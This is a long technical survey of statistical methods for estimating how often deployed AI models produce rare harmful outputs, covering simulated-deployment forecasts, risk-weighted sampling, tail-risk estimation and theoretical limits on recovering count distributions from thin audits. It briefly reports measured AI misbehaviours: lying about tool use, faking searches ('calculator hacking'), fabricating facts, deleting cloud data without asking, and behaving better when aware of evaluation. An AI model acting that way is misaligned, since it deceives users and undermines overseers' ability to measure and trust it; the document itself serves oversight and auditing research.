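| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Evaluation awareness | 2.7 | 10.3 | 2.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecast rates with realised rates across 60 pairs of a category and a model release. The two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by roughly ten times more.

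The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some categories are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will have a high correlation on a logarithmic scale. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

Williams and colleagues had registered a test against that same assumption. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of cases later observed. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test found no evidence that it was better overall (p = 0.66). The score gives most weight to common behaviours, so the simulation lost a lot on fabricated facts and gained a lot on lying about tools. It was more useful where behaviour had changed. Of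 the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it came closer than the old rate in eight.

The test was only partly a forecast. The team registered predictions before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, it replaced them with predictions from an improved simulation. The team later found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting this made the old rates a stronger baseline and raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

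The largest miss was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 turns and the realised rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Chance can't explain this. At the realised rate, 200,000 simulated turns would contain about 70 cases, with a standard deviation of about 8, whereas the forecast corresponds to three or four. A larger sample would have made the forecast more precise but would not have corrected it. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and estimate that without those differences the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

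OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a newer simulation, in which Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed the same 54,218 coding tasks from the company's internal traffic. An automatic monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Despite the large number of tasks, these counts have relative errors of about 17% and 12%. OpenAI reports 53% fewer serious actions for Astra, but if the two counts are treated as independent, the 95% interval for that reduction is about 30% to 70%. Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and this awareness could make it behave better in the simulation than in real use. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such awareness, the reduction was about 57%.

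### How rare a behaviour can be and still show up

Williams and colleagues also wanted to detect kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to track. They calculated how common a new kind would have to be for them to almost certainly find it in their audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations.

They assumed that the audit would recognise any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They also assumed there were at most ten new kinds, and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them. Dividing the 5% equally among ten kinds allows each a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. For an approximately Poisson count, this requires an expected count of 20. The threshold is therefore 20 divided by 700,000, or 0.00286%, about one turn in 35,000.

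The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic. This suggests that none was more common than the threshold, provided the audit notices anything that appears ten times. The evidence for that is thin, because calculator hacking was the only new kind the team knew of in any of the four releases, and they showed after the fact that the audit would have caught it in GPT-5.1, where it was fairly common. The threshold is also high in absolute terms, since a behaviour just below it would still occur about 28,000 times in a billion turns.

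OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, the 200,000 conversations from each of the older models would contain about one case. Williams and colleagues add that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%, and a simulation would need 200 million conversations to reach an expected count of 20. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the resulting bias. They leave this to future work, but survey statisticians have long had the tools for it.

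### Sampling by risk and weighting back

An auditor can label suspicious outputs more often than others and still get an unbiased estimate of T, the total number of harmful outputs, as long as each output's probability of selection, π, is known. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator adds 1/π for every harmful output in the sample. Each harmful output adds 1/π with probability π and nothing otherwise, so it adds 1 on average, and the estimate averages T. When every output has the same probability p, the estimate is again X/p. The correction for triggered audits applies the same principle to whole accounts.

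The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator is the version for sampling with replacement, where the same output can be drawn more than once. The auditor makes m draws, each of which picks a given output with known probability q. A draw scores 1/q if the output is harmful and 0 if not, and the average score is an unbiased estimate of T.

Take a log of one million outputs, 1,000 of them harmful, and an auditor who can afford about 20,000 labels. An automatic filter has flagged 20,000 outputs as suspicious, and 800 of these are harmful. The other 200 harmful outputs are among the 980,000 unflagged ones. The auditor could sample everything at the same rate, divide the labels equally between flagged and unflagged outputs, or favour the unflagged ones:

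| Flagged outputs labelled | Unflagged outputs labelled | Harmful outputs expected in sample | Standard deviation of estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 19,600 | 20 | 221 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 402 | 142 |
| 4,000 | 16,000 | 163 | 123 |

When the labels are divided equally between the two groups, each harmful output from the flagged group counts as 2 and each from the unflagged group counts as 98. If the auditor finds 395 in the flagged group and 3 in the unflagged group, the estimated total is 790 + 294 = 1,084. Without the weights, the auditor would divide 398 harmful outputs by 20,000 labels and put the average rate at 2%, when it is really 0.1%.

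Equal division finds 20 times as many harmful outputs as uniform sampling but reduces the error by only about a third. About 400 of them come from the flagged group, but nearly all the error comes from the two or three in the unflagged group, each of which moves the estimate by 98. The third design finds fewer harmful outputs than the second but is more precise, because it assigns more labels where the weights are large. The number of harmful outputs found is therefore not a good guide to precision when the weights are unequal.

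Labelling only flagged outputs would be worse than any of these. The estimate would settle at 800 no matter how many outputs the auditor labelled, and the auditor could not detect the missing 200 from the sample. Every output needs some chance of selection, including those the filter does not flag.

Pinterest has run a system of this kind every day for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. Each item gets a sampling weight

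w = C · (s^γ + ε)

where C is the item's number of views that day and s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponent γ, normally 1, sets how strongly the sample favours risky items. The small positive number ε is the floor that gives even the safest-looking viewed item some chance of selection. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so new content isn't left out.

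To draw the sample in a single pass, the system gives each item the random number −log(U)/w, with U uniform between 0 and 1, and keeps the items with the smallest numbers. A language model labels these items. The system weights each one by the inverse of its selection probability and divides estimated violating views by estimated total views. Sampling by risk scores as well as views increased the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone.

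Dobi and colleagues monitor the weights with Leslie Kish's effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of items labelled when all weights are equal, and falls as a few items account for more of the total weight. In the example above, 10,000 weights of 2 and 10,000 of 98 give an effective sample size of about 10,400 from 20,000 labels.

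The effective sample size can mislead if read alone. It ignores where the harmful outputs are, so it makes equal division look less precise than uniform sampling, although equal division is more precise. It can also miss a loss of precision. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores less accurate in a simulation, the confidence interval widened by up to 63% while the effective sample size hardly changed, so they also track the number of violating items found. The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, so the bad risk scores reduced precision without causing bias.

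Favouring risky items too strongly can widen the confidence interval. In another simulation with 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. The effective sample size had fallen to about 1% of the labels, and a few items with very large weights determined each estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

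These results come from images and videos on a content platform and from synthetic data. The same estimator would work on AI logs, and it would be simpler to use there because most outputs have a single reader, so C can be set to 1. The gain in precision would depend on how well a filter that takes little compute can pick out harmful outputs.

Reweighting also does not give the count distribution. Dobi and colleagues discuss user reach, the share of active users who saw at least one violating item in a day. Its counterpart in an AI log is the share of accounts with at least one harmful output, which is 1 − N_0/(number of accounts). Their daily sample of items doesn't provide user reach, and they leave it to future work, suggesting that one might sample users first and then views within each user.

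### A model's chance of harm on a given prompt

Several methods published in 2026 estimate much smaller probabilities than OpenAI's simulations can, with far fewer samples. But they measure a different quantity, the probability that a model responds harmfully to a given prompt. This is closer to a propensity than to a count, and it is defined even if no user has ever sent the prompt.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling, which applies inverse-probability weighting to the model's own responses. The method creates an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful responses more likely. It samples from this version and weights each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. In the experiments, the results matched brute-force estimates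 with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the need for a second model. They generate many responses at once and pause at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in harm. They then keep more copies in the groups that seem likely to end in harm and fewer in crowded groups that seem harmless, without changing any group's total weight. The final weights of the harmful responses add up to an unbiased estimate of the probability of harm, even if the grouping works badly. They say ordinary sampling may take about a million responses to estimate a probability of one in 100,000.

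The expected average rate for a log is the mean, over all its prompts, of the model's probability of giving a harmful response to each. Suppose this mean is 0.1%. If every prompt has a 0.1% chance of a harmful response, precise estimates for a few prompts are enough to find the rate. If one prompt in a thousand always gets a harmful response and the others never do, the difficulty is finding those prompts, which the new methods don't help with.

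Real prompts probably fall somewhere in between, but they clearly vary a lot. In *Estimating Tail Risks*, another model reworded harmful requests without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would respond harmfully from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to a log in which users have phrased the same request in many ways. The experiments also used fixed sets of prompts, and the method requires access to the model's weights. The paper describes estimating frequencies over realistic everyday prompts as a valuable extension.

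Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, do average over a distribution of inputs, and they estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. But they specify the input distribution themselves, and the event they study is a small model, with at most four layers, ranking one particular token highest. Even in this simple setting, methods that search for triggering inputs often find none for the rarest tokens and return zero, while an established alternative tends to overestimate because it treats related parts of the model's internal state as independent.

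## What no estimator can learn from a thin sample

The naive estimator recovers little from a thinned sample. A better estimator might recover more, but statisticians have worked out how much more is possible, and at low sampling rates it is often very little. Some questions cannot be answered however many accounts the auditor samples.

A quantity is identifiable if sampling outputs in the same way from unlimited accounts would determine it. The distribution of true counts is identifiable under thinning, because the sampling matrix has an inverse whenever the sampling rate p is known and above zero. Estimating it can still take an impractical amount of data. At a sampling rate of 10%, the naive estimator can estimate the number of accounts with ten harmful outputs to within 10% only if there are at least about a trillion such accounts.

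The distribution of propensities is not identifiable from a few labelled outputs per account, because different populations can produce exactly the same data. Sampling more accounts in the same way will never distinguish them, so the auditor has to label more outputs per account or add an assumption.

### Counts and the threshold at one half

*Sample complexity of population recovery* (Polyanskiy, Suresh and Wu, 2017) gives the sharpest result on counts, for a problem about polls. Respondents answer a list of yes-or-no questions but skip each one with a fixed probability, and the aim is to estimate how common each complete set of answers is. Up to modest factors, this is as hard as estimating the share of respondents whose true answers are all "no".

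In an audit, a respondent is an account and a question is an output. "Yes" means harmful, and a skipped question is an output that the auditor did not sample. The share of all-"no" respondents becomes the share of accounts with no harmful outputs. The theorem gives the mean squared error of the best possible estimator on the log that is least favourable to it. With n accounts, this error falls as

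- 1/n if p is at least one half
- n^(−p/(1−p)), up to logarithmic factors, if p is below one half

The first rate is the usual one in statistics, where quadrupling the data halves the typical error. When p is below one half, Polyanskiy and colleagues describe the loss as a drop in effective sample size from n to n^(p/(1−p)). The table applies their formula to a billion accounts, ignoring logarithmic factors.

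| Sampling rate p | Effective number of accounts, out of a billion | Factor by which n must grow to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 billion | 4 |
| 0.4 | 1 million | 8 |
| 0.25 | 1,000 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 178 | 256 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 262,144 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 270 billion |

At a sampling rate of 10%, a billion accounts provide about as much information on this question as ten fully audited accounts. The theorem then guarantees a typical error of at most 32 percentage points, a bound too loose to be very useful.

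The bound applies to estimators that use only the number of harmful outputs sampled from each account. An auditor also sees the number of harmless outputs sampled, but this adds almost no information if the accounts have enough outputs. De, O'Donnell and Servedio (2018), in *Sharp bounds for population recovery*, independently proved similar bounds for low sampling rates.

The threshold of one half comes from the weights in the inverse matrix. Recall that a count distribution can be written as the polynomial N_0 + N_1x + N_2x² + ..., and that thinning replaces x with (1 − p) + px. The expected observed distribution therefore satisfies

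E[N*_0] + E[N*_1]·y + E[N*_2]·y² + ... = N_0 + N_1x + N_2x² + ..., where x = (1 − p) + py

Setting x to zero leaves only N_0 on the right and requires y = −(1 − p)/p. The powers of this y are the weights in the naive estimate of N_0. If p is at least one half, no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the estimated share of clean accounts has a variance of at most 1/n.

At a sampling rate of 10%, y is −9, and an account with j harmful outputs adds exactly 9ʲ to the variance of the estimated number of clean accounts. An account with one harmful output adds 9, an account with five adds 59,049, and an account with ten adds about 3.5 billion.

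The same polynomial shows why no other estimator can avoid the problem. The sample determines the left-hand side well for y between −1 and 1, where no weight exceeds 1, which corresponds to x between 1 − 2p and 1. If p is at least one half, that range includes x = 0, where the polynomial gives the answer. At a sampling rate of 10%, the range is only 0.8 to 1, so the auditor has to extrapolate. Two polynomials can be almost equal between 0.8 and 1 and still differ greatly at 0. If they differ by (1 − x)⁵, for example, the gap is at most 0.00032 in that range but equals 1 at x = 0.

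An estimator can still do better than the naive one by accepting some bias in return for smaller weights. Moitra and Saks proved that suitable weights exist for every sampling rate above zero, and Polyanskiy and colleagues found the fastest rate at which the resulting error can shrink as the sample grows. To show that no estimator does better, they built pairs of logs whose samples are nearly impossible to tell apart. They started from a geometric distribution, in which the number of accounts falls by a constant factor with each additional harmful output, then added a small perturbation to get one log and subtracted it to get the other. At a sampling rate of 10%, this gives two logs whose shares of clean accounts differ by about one percentage point. No account in either log has more than about 380 harmful outputs, yet a sample from 200 trillion accounts would not reliably distinguish the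 two logs.

### How far the worst case applies

The theorem allows an account any number of harmful outputs. If the maximum is known to be M, the variance of the naive estimate is at most ((1 − p)/p)ᴹ/n, so the error falls as 1/n again at any sampling rate. *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2021) makes the same point about any fixed maximum. But the constant can be large. At a sampling rate of 10%, a billion accounts give an effective sample size of at least 12 million if M is 2, about 17,000 if M is 5, and 23 if M is 8. From M = 9 upwards, the naive estimator's guarantee is worse than the general one.

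The maximum number of harmful outputs an account could have must come from outside the sample, since the sample misses most harmful outputs. A developer knows how many outputs each account has, and an account with five outputs can't have more than five harmful ones. This limit is useful for new or rarely used accounts, but not for the heavy users who may matter most.

The rarity of harmful outputs rules out some extreme logs, because a log with 1,000 harmful outputs has at most 1,000 affected accounts. But it doesn't remove the problem. Polyanskiy and Wu studied an equivalent one, estimating how many different colours of ball an urn contains from a random sample. Each ball represents a harmful output, and its colour represents the affected account. The threshold is still one half, and the rate below it is the same, except that n is now the largest possible number of harmful outputs. With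 up to a million harmful outputs and a sampling rate of 10%, their bound on the typical error is about 460,000 accounts.

These are worst cases, and a real log may be much easier to estimate from. In the earlier two-bin log of 10,000 accounts, the naive estimate of the number of clean accounts has a standard deviation of only 124, because the 800 accounts with one harmful output add 7,200 to the variance and the 100 accounts with two add 8,100. But an auditor who doesn't know the counts can't be sure that the log is one of the easy ones.

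More modest questions can avoid the threshold. A 10% sample is also a random half of a 20% sample, so predicting what the larger sample would show is a problem with a sampling rate of one half. The weights are then 1 and −1, and the expected number of additional accounts that would show a harmful output is

N*_1 − N*_2 + N*_3 − ...

Polyanskiy and Wu trace this formula to a 1956 paper by Good and Toulmin. In the earlier example of 900 accounts with one harmful output and 100 with five, a 10% sample should show 131 affected accounts. The formula predicts that a 20% sample would show 116 more, for a total of 247, which is the correct expectation. Predictions for samples more than twice the size of the original use the same growing weights as before.

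Estimating the whole count distribution is harder than estimating the share of clean accounts. *Extrapolating the profile of a finite population* (Jana, Polyanskiy and Wu, 2020) measures the error by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute errors in the shares. When the sample is any constant fraction of the population, the best possible error falls only as one over the logarithm of the population size. Halving the error therefore means squaring the population, for example from a million harmful outputs to a trillion. Reading more than half of the outputs makes the share of clean accounts easy to estimate, but it doesn't remove this limit on the full distribution.

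### Propensities and the first few moments

Suppose the auditor labels t outputs from each account, and each is harmful independently with probability θ, the account's propensity. The expected share of accounts that show k harmful outputs is

C(t, k) · E[θᵏ(1 − θ)ᵗ⁻ᵏ]

where E is the average over accounts. Multiplying out the brackets leaves only powers of θ up to θᵗ. The data therefore depend only on the averages of θ, θ², ..., θᵗ, which are the first t moments of the distribution of propensities. As Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) explain in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, the data contain no information about the distribution beyond these moments.

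With one label per account, the auditor can learn only the average rate. The OpenAI simulation study described earlier graded one response per conversation, so its data can't show whether propensities vary between conversations at all. With two labels, the second moment is identifiable too, but very different populations can still share both moments:

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
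| Propensities | 3/4 of accounts at 0, 1/4 at 4% | 27/28 of accounts at 2/3%, 1/28 at 10% |
| Average of θ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average of θ² | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Accounts per million showing none of two harmful | 980,400 | 980,400 |
| Accounts per million showing one of two | 19,200 | 19,200 |
| Accounts per million showing two of two | 400 | 400 |
| Accounts still clean after 100 outputs | 75% | 49% |

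In Population A, most accounts are at no risk. In Population B, every account is at some risk, and about one in 28 has a propensity of 10%. The auditor might want to restrict the accounts with a 10% propensity, but can't tell from the data whether they exist. A third label per account would make the populations distinguishable, because about 16 in a million accounts would show three harmful outputs in Population A, compared with about 36 in Population B.

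Two labels per account still provide some information about how concentrated harmful outputs are. If every account had a propensity of 1%, only 100 accounts per million would show two harmful outputs, so 400 is clear evidence that propensities vary. Dividing the second moment by the first gives the probability that an account's second output is harmful if its first was. This probability is 4% in both populations, four times the average rate.

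Tian and colleagues estimate the k-th moment by taking every set of k labelled outputs within an account and computing the fraction of sets in which all k are harmful. The average of this fraction over accounts is an unbiased estimate of the moment. Occasionally a few moments are almost enough to determine the distribution. From about 8,000 litters of dogs, they estimated the average probability that a puppy is male at 0.497 and the average of its square at 0.249. These values imply that the probability barely varies between litters, so its distribution must be close to a single spike at one half. Harmful outputs are unlikely to be spread so evenly across accounts.

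### Error rates for the distribution of propensities

Tian and colleagues measure how far an estimated distribution is from the true one using the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of earth, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves.

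*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of why it is sensible to measure error by Wasserstein distance. Suppose every account has a true propensity of 50%. An estimate that every account has 45% is a Wasserstein distance of 0.05 from the truth, while an estimate that half have 0% and half have 100% is 0.5 away. Total variation gives both estimates the worst possible score, because neither puts any accounts at exactly 50%.

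Populations A and B are about 0.014 apart, or 1.4 percentage points, so any estimate based on two labels per account must be at least 0.7 points from one of them. Tian and colleagues generalise this argument to any number t of labels per account, using two distributions that share their first t moments but are more than 1/(2t) apart. No estimator can therefore have a worst-case expected error below 1/(4t), even with unlimited accounts.

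The simplest estimator uses each account's observed share of harmful outputs as that account's propensity, and its error falls only as 1/√t. Tian and colleagues instead look for a distribution whose moments match the estimated ones. Their error is at most π/t plus a term for noise in the moments, which shrinks as the number of accounts grows. With enough accounts, their method is therefore accurate to within a constant multiple of 1/t, and no method can improve on that rate.

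The noise term contains a factor of 3ᵗ so, taken literally, it falls to 0.1 only with about 600 trillion accounts when t = 10 and the confidence level is 95%. The method did much better in practice when Tian and colleagues tested it on 25,156 airline flights, using six or ten records of each to estimate how the probability of delay varied between flights. The result closely matched the distribution calculated from at least 50 records per flight. But delays are common, so this is only weak evidence about rare harmful outputs.

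Vinayak and colleagues analysed maximum likelihood, which chooses the distribution that makes the observed data most probable. With N accounts, its error falls as 1/t while t is at most on the order of log N, and then as 1/√(t log N) until t reaches roughly N^(2/9). They proved that no method can beat either rate by more than a constant factor. *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (Musco, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2024) raised the upper limit on t for the second rate to roughly N^(1/4).

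All these rates describe errors on a scale from 0 to 1, which is very coarse when harm is rare. If the average propensity is 0.1%, a useless estimate of zero for every account is only 0.001 from the true distribution in Wasserstein distance. The π/t bound doesn't fall below that error until t exceeds about 3,100.

A known ceiling on propensities would help. Musco and colleagues note that the error from matching a given number of exact moments is proportional to the width of the range of possible values, so if no propensity exceeds 10%, the error bound is ten times smaller. However, small propensities make the higher moments hard to estimate. In Population A, only about one account in 39 million would show five harmful outputs out of five, so few auditors have enough accounts to estimate the fifth moment, even though five labels per account are enough to identify it.

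### How well a sample can answer a given question

Auditors rarely need the whole distribution. They may want the share of clean accounts, the average count of harmful outputs per account, or the share of accounts above some threshold. Each is a linear question, meaning that its answer is the average over all accounts of a value h(j), where j is the account's number of harmful outputs. For the share of clean accounts, h(0) is 1 and the other values are 0. For the average count, h(j) = j.

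A simple way to answer a linear question is to give each account a score g(i) that depends only on i, the number of harmful outputs it shows, and then average the scores. For every true count j, the expected score, which is the sum of g(i)P(i, j) over i, should be close to h(j). The bias is at most the largest gap between the two. The scores should also be small, because the standard deviation of their average is at most the largest |g(i)| divided by √n.

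Finding the scores that minimise the sum of these two limits is a linear programme, an optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. Every linear programme has a dual, a second problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual is to find two populations whose answers differ as much as possible but whose expected samples are too similar for n accounts to distinguish reliably. Because the two populations produce almost the same data, any estimator must be wrong about at least one of them. Statisticians had long used such pairs to prove limits on estimators, a technique known as Le Cam's method.

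The duality connects the best scores to the hardest pair. Polyanskiy and colleagues used it to prove their theorem on counts, and Polyanskiy and Wu made it more precise with a different measure of how similar two samples are. They proved that, under mild conditions, the best scoring rule's worst-case typical error is at most 1 + √e (about 2.65) times the smallest any estimator can achieve. This bound holds for accounts drawn at random from a large population, and they give a looser version for a fixed set of accounts. An auditor who solves the programme and finds the error too large therefore has little to gain from a cleverer method unless it adds assumptions or data.

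The same reasoning applies to propensities, with θ in place of j. Take the share of accounts with a propensity of at least 5%, and suppose that unlimited accounts with two labels each have produced the figures in the table above. Consider the function

q(θ) = ((θ − 0.0025)/0.0475)²

The function q is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever θ is 5% or more. Its average over accounts is therefore at least as large as the share of accounts with a propensity of 5% or more. Because q is quadratic, the two known moments determine its average, which is 15.8%, so the share can't be higher than that. The dual problem gives a population that reaches this limit, in which 15.8% of accounts have a propensity of exactly 5% and the rest have 0.25%. This population produces exactly the same data as Populations A and B. In Population A the share is zero, so the data are compatible with any share from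 0 to 15.8%, even though they fix the average propensity at exactly 1%.

The average is easier to estimate because its h is just θ, a polynomial of degree one. With t labels per account, the expected score is a polynomial in θ of degree at most t, so a score can give an unbiased estimate only if h is such a polynomial. For a threshold question, h jumps from 0 to 1 at the cutoff, which no polynomial does. More labels per account can narrow the range of possible shares, but they reduce it to a single number only in special cases. Population A is one of these, because a third label per account would let the auditor work out that every propensity is either 0 or 4%.

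An average can be easier to estimate than the underlying distribution, even when both are identifiable. Polyanskiy and Wu discuss medical studies in which a patient's event happens at an unknown time, and researchers check only once, at a random time, whether it has happened. With n patients, the squared error for the average event time falls as 1/n, but the squared error for the share of patients whose event comes before a given date falls only as n^(−2/3), under a mild smoothness condition. At that slower rate, a million patients reduce the squared error about as much as 10,000 would at the 1/n rate.

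Linear programming can also find the range of answers consistent with a particular sample, which is often more useful than a worst case. *Predicting discovery rates of genomic features* (2014) uses it to predict how many genetic variants a larger study would find. The programme considers every frequency distribution that could have produced the observed subsample and returns the lowest and highest predictions. An auditor could bound the number of accounts above a threshold in the same way, but would have to allow for sampling noise, because the basic version treats the observed frequencies as exact.

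## Penalised least squares and other stabilised inversions

An auditor who can't collect more data can still add assumptions. The naive estimator makes almost none and fits the observed counts exactly, including their noise. Regularisation gives up the exact fit to get a less variable estimate. The auditor looks for a count distribution that fits the sample about as well as chance variation allows and also has some property expected of the true distribution, such as smoothness.

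### The penalised estimator, term by term

Zhang and colleagues choose the count distribution N that minimises

(PN − N*)ᵀ C⁻¹ (PN − N*) + λ · ‖DN‖²

under two constraints: no N_j may be negative, and together they must add up to the known number of accounts.

The first term is a weighted misfit between the expected sample PN and the observed sample N*, whose covariance matrix is C. When C is diagonal, the term is the sum over bins of the squared gap divided by the bin's variance. A gap of 10 accounts adds 1 to the misfit in a bin with variance 100, and 100 in a bin with variance 1.

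The second term, the penalty, is the sum of the squared second differences of the counts, multiplied by a weight λ. The matrix D computes these differences, N_j − 2N_{j+1} + N_{j+2}, which are zero when three neighbouring counts lie on a straight line and large when the middle count is far from the line joining the other two.

Logs A and B from the discussion of oscillation, which can't be distinguished using a 10% sample, show the effect of this penalty. Their average has 500, 2,500, 5,000, 5,000, 2,500 and 500 accounts with zero to five harmful outputs, and its expected sample is practically the same as theirs. But its squared second differences add up to 13 million, compared with 846 million for either A or B, so the penalty selects the average. If the true log is A, the estimate is wrong at every count, and the error can't be detected from the sample.

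At λ = 0 only the constraints restrain the fit. As λ grows, the estimate approaches a straight line.

### Fitting it

The calculation needs a value for C, which depends on the unknown N. Zhang and colleagues take the variances from the Poisson approximation and estimate the means by smoothing the observed counts. They ignore correlations between bins, because in a network these depend on how many neighbours each pair of vertices shares. They then add a small number δ to every variance, since a bin with an estimated variance of zero would otherwise have infinite weight.

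An auditor of AI outputs could do better on this point, because accounts share no outputs and so, under thinning, N and P determine the whole covariance matrix C. The auditor could fit N, compute C from the fit, and repeat until neither changes much.

With C fixed, the problem is a quadratic programme, the minimisation of a quadratic function under linear constraints. The function is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and standard software solves the problem reliably.

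The remaining choice is λ. Ordinary cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest, assumes that the observations are independent and identically distributed. The bins are neither. Zhang and colleagues instead use Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates how far the fitted sample is from the expected one without knowing the truth. Apart from a constant that doesn't depend on λ, it comes to

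misfit + 2 × flexibility

Flexibility measures how strongly the fitted sample responds to changes in the observed sample. The naive estimator's fitted sample follows every change exactly, so the misfit is zero and the flexibility equals the number of bins. With a very large λ, only the slope of a straight line can vary, so the flexibility is about 1 and the misfit is usually large. The best λ lies between these extremes.

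The constraints make flexibility hard to calculate, so the method measures it by simulation. It adds small random numbers to the observed counts, fits the model again, and records how far the fitted sample moves in the same direction as those numbers. Zhang and colleagues average this over 100 repetitions, so each candidate λ takes 101 fits.

A weakness of this score is that it measures the accuracy of the fitted sample rather than of the estimated N. Since logs A and B predict almost the same sample, an estimator that returned either of them would score nearly as well as one that returned the truth. A good score shows that λ suits the data, but it gives little assurance about the features that sampling has erased.

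### What the constraints repair in the two-bin log

Fixing the total at 10,000 does not change the estimates for the log with 9,100 clean accounts, 800 with one harmful output and 100 with two, because the naive estimates already add up to 10,000.

Non-negativity constraints help only in extreme samples. If 98 accounts show one harmful output and six show two, the naive estimate is −100 accounts with one and 600 with two. The constrained fit, with variances taken from the observed counts, gives 0 and about 547, which is possible but still a poor estimate. If five or fewer accounts show two, the naive estimates are already non-negative, so the constraints do not stabilise them.

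With three bins, the penalty also acts on only one second difference, N_0 − 2N_1 + N_2, which is 7,600 in the true log. Reducing it means moving accounts out of the clean bin. An extremely large λ would leave 6,667 clean accounts and assign one harmful output to each of the other 3,333, which is more than three times the true number of affected accounts.

### Results on networks and internet traffic

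Zhang and colleagues measure accuracy with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A distance of 0.42 means that, for some degree, the estimated share of vertices with that degree or lower is off by 42 percentage points.

Their simulations used random networks in which every pair of vertices had the same chance of an edge, and others in which the vertices formed two blocks with different densities. They drew 100 samples per setting, at sampling rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Under induced subgraph sampling, whose matrix is close to thinning, the penalised estimate was much closer to the truth than the raw sample was, and they judged it fairly good even at 10%. Under ego-centric sampling, where inversion changes little, the raw sample did about as well as the penalised estimate.

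The tests on real data used communities from three social networks, sampled at 30%, with 20 samples for each of nine sets of communities:

| Network | Average degree | Median distance, raw sample | Median distance, penalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendster | 41–57 | 0.42–0.48 | 0.014–0.022 |
| Orkut | 40–63 | 0.41–0.43 | 0.010–0.018 |
| LiveJournal | 33–117 | 0.27–0.30 | 0.043–0.064 |

For Friendster's five largest communities the distance fell from 0.42 to 0.02, and for one LiveJournal set from 0.27 to 0.06.

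These improvements are large, but the baseline is weak. At a sampling rate of 30%, a sampled vertex shows only about 30% of its edges, so the raw distribution sits far to the left of the true one. Dividing each observed degree by 0.3 would probably have closed much of the gap, but the comparison doesn't include that correction. The simulations also used information that an auditor wouldn't have. The assumed maximum degree was 1.1 times the true one, and the search range for λ extended three orders of magnitude either side of the best value.

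The networks were also dense. Their average degree was at least 33, so at a sampling rate of 30% a typical vertex had ten or more edges in the sample. In an audit of deployment logs, the sample may well contain none of the harmful outputs from a typical account that has them.

Zhang and colleagues also used their estimates to bound how fast a virus or rumour must spread to persist, and the bounds were accurate. Two of the bounds depend only on the average degree and the average squared degree. An auditor wouldn't need the penalised estimator for the corresponding quantities in a log, because thinning multiplies the average of j by p and the average of j(j − 1) by p². Dividing the sample averages by p and p² respectively recovers both.

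Antunes, Pipiras and Jacinto (2019), in *Regularized inversion of flow size distribution*, applied penalised weighted least squares to the sizes of packet flows in internet traffic. On two real traffic traces, the method outperformed unpenalised inversion under every sampling scheme they tried. It also made the simplest schemes usable at low sampling rates, where unpenalised inversion had failed.

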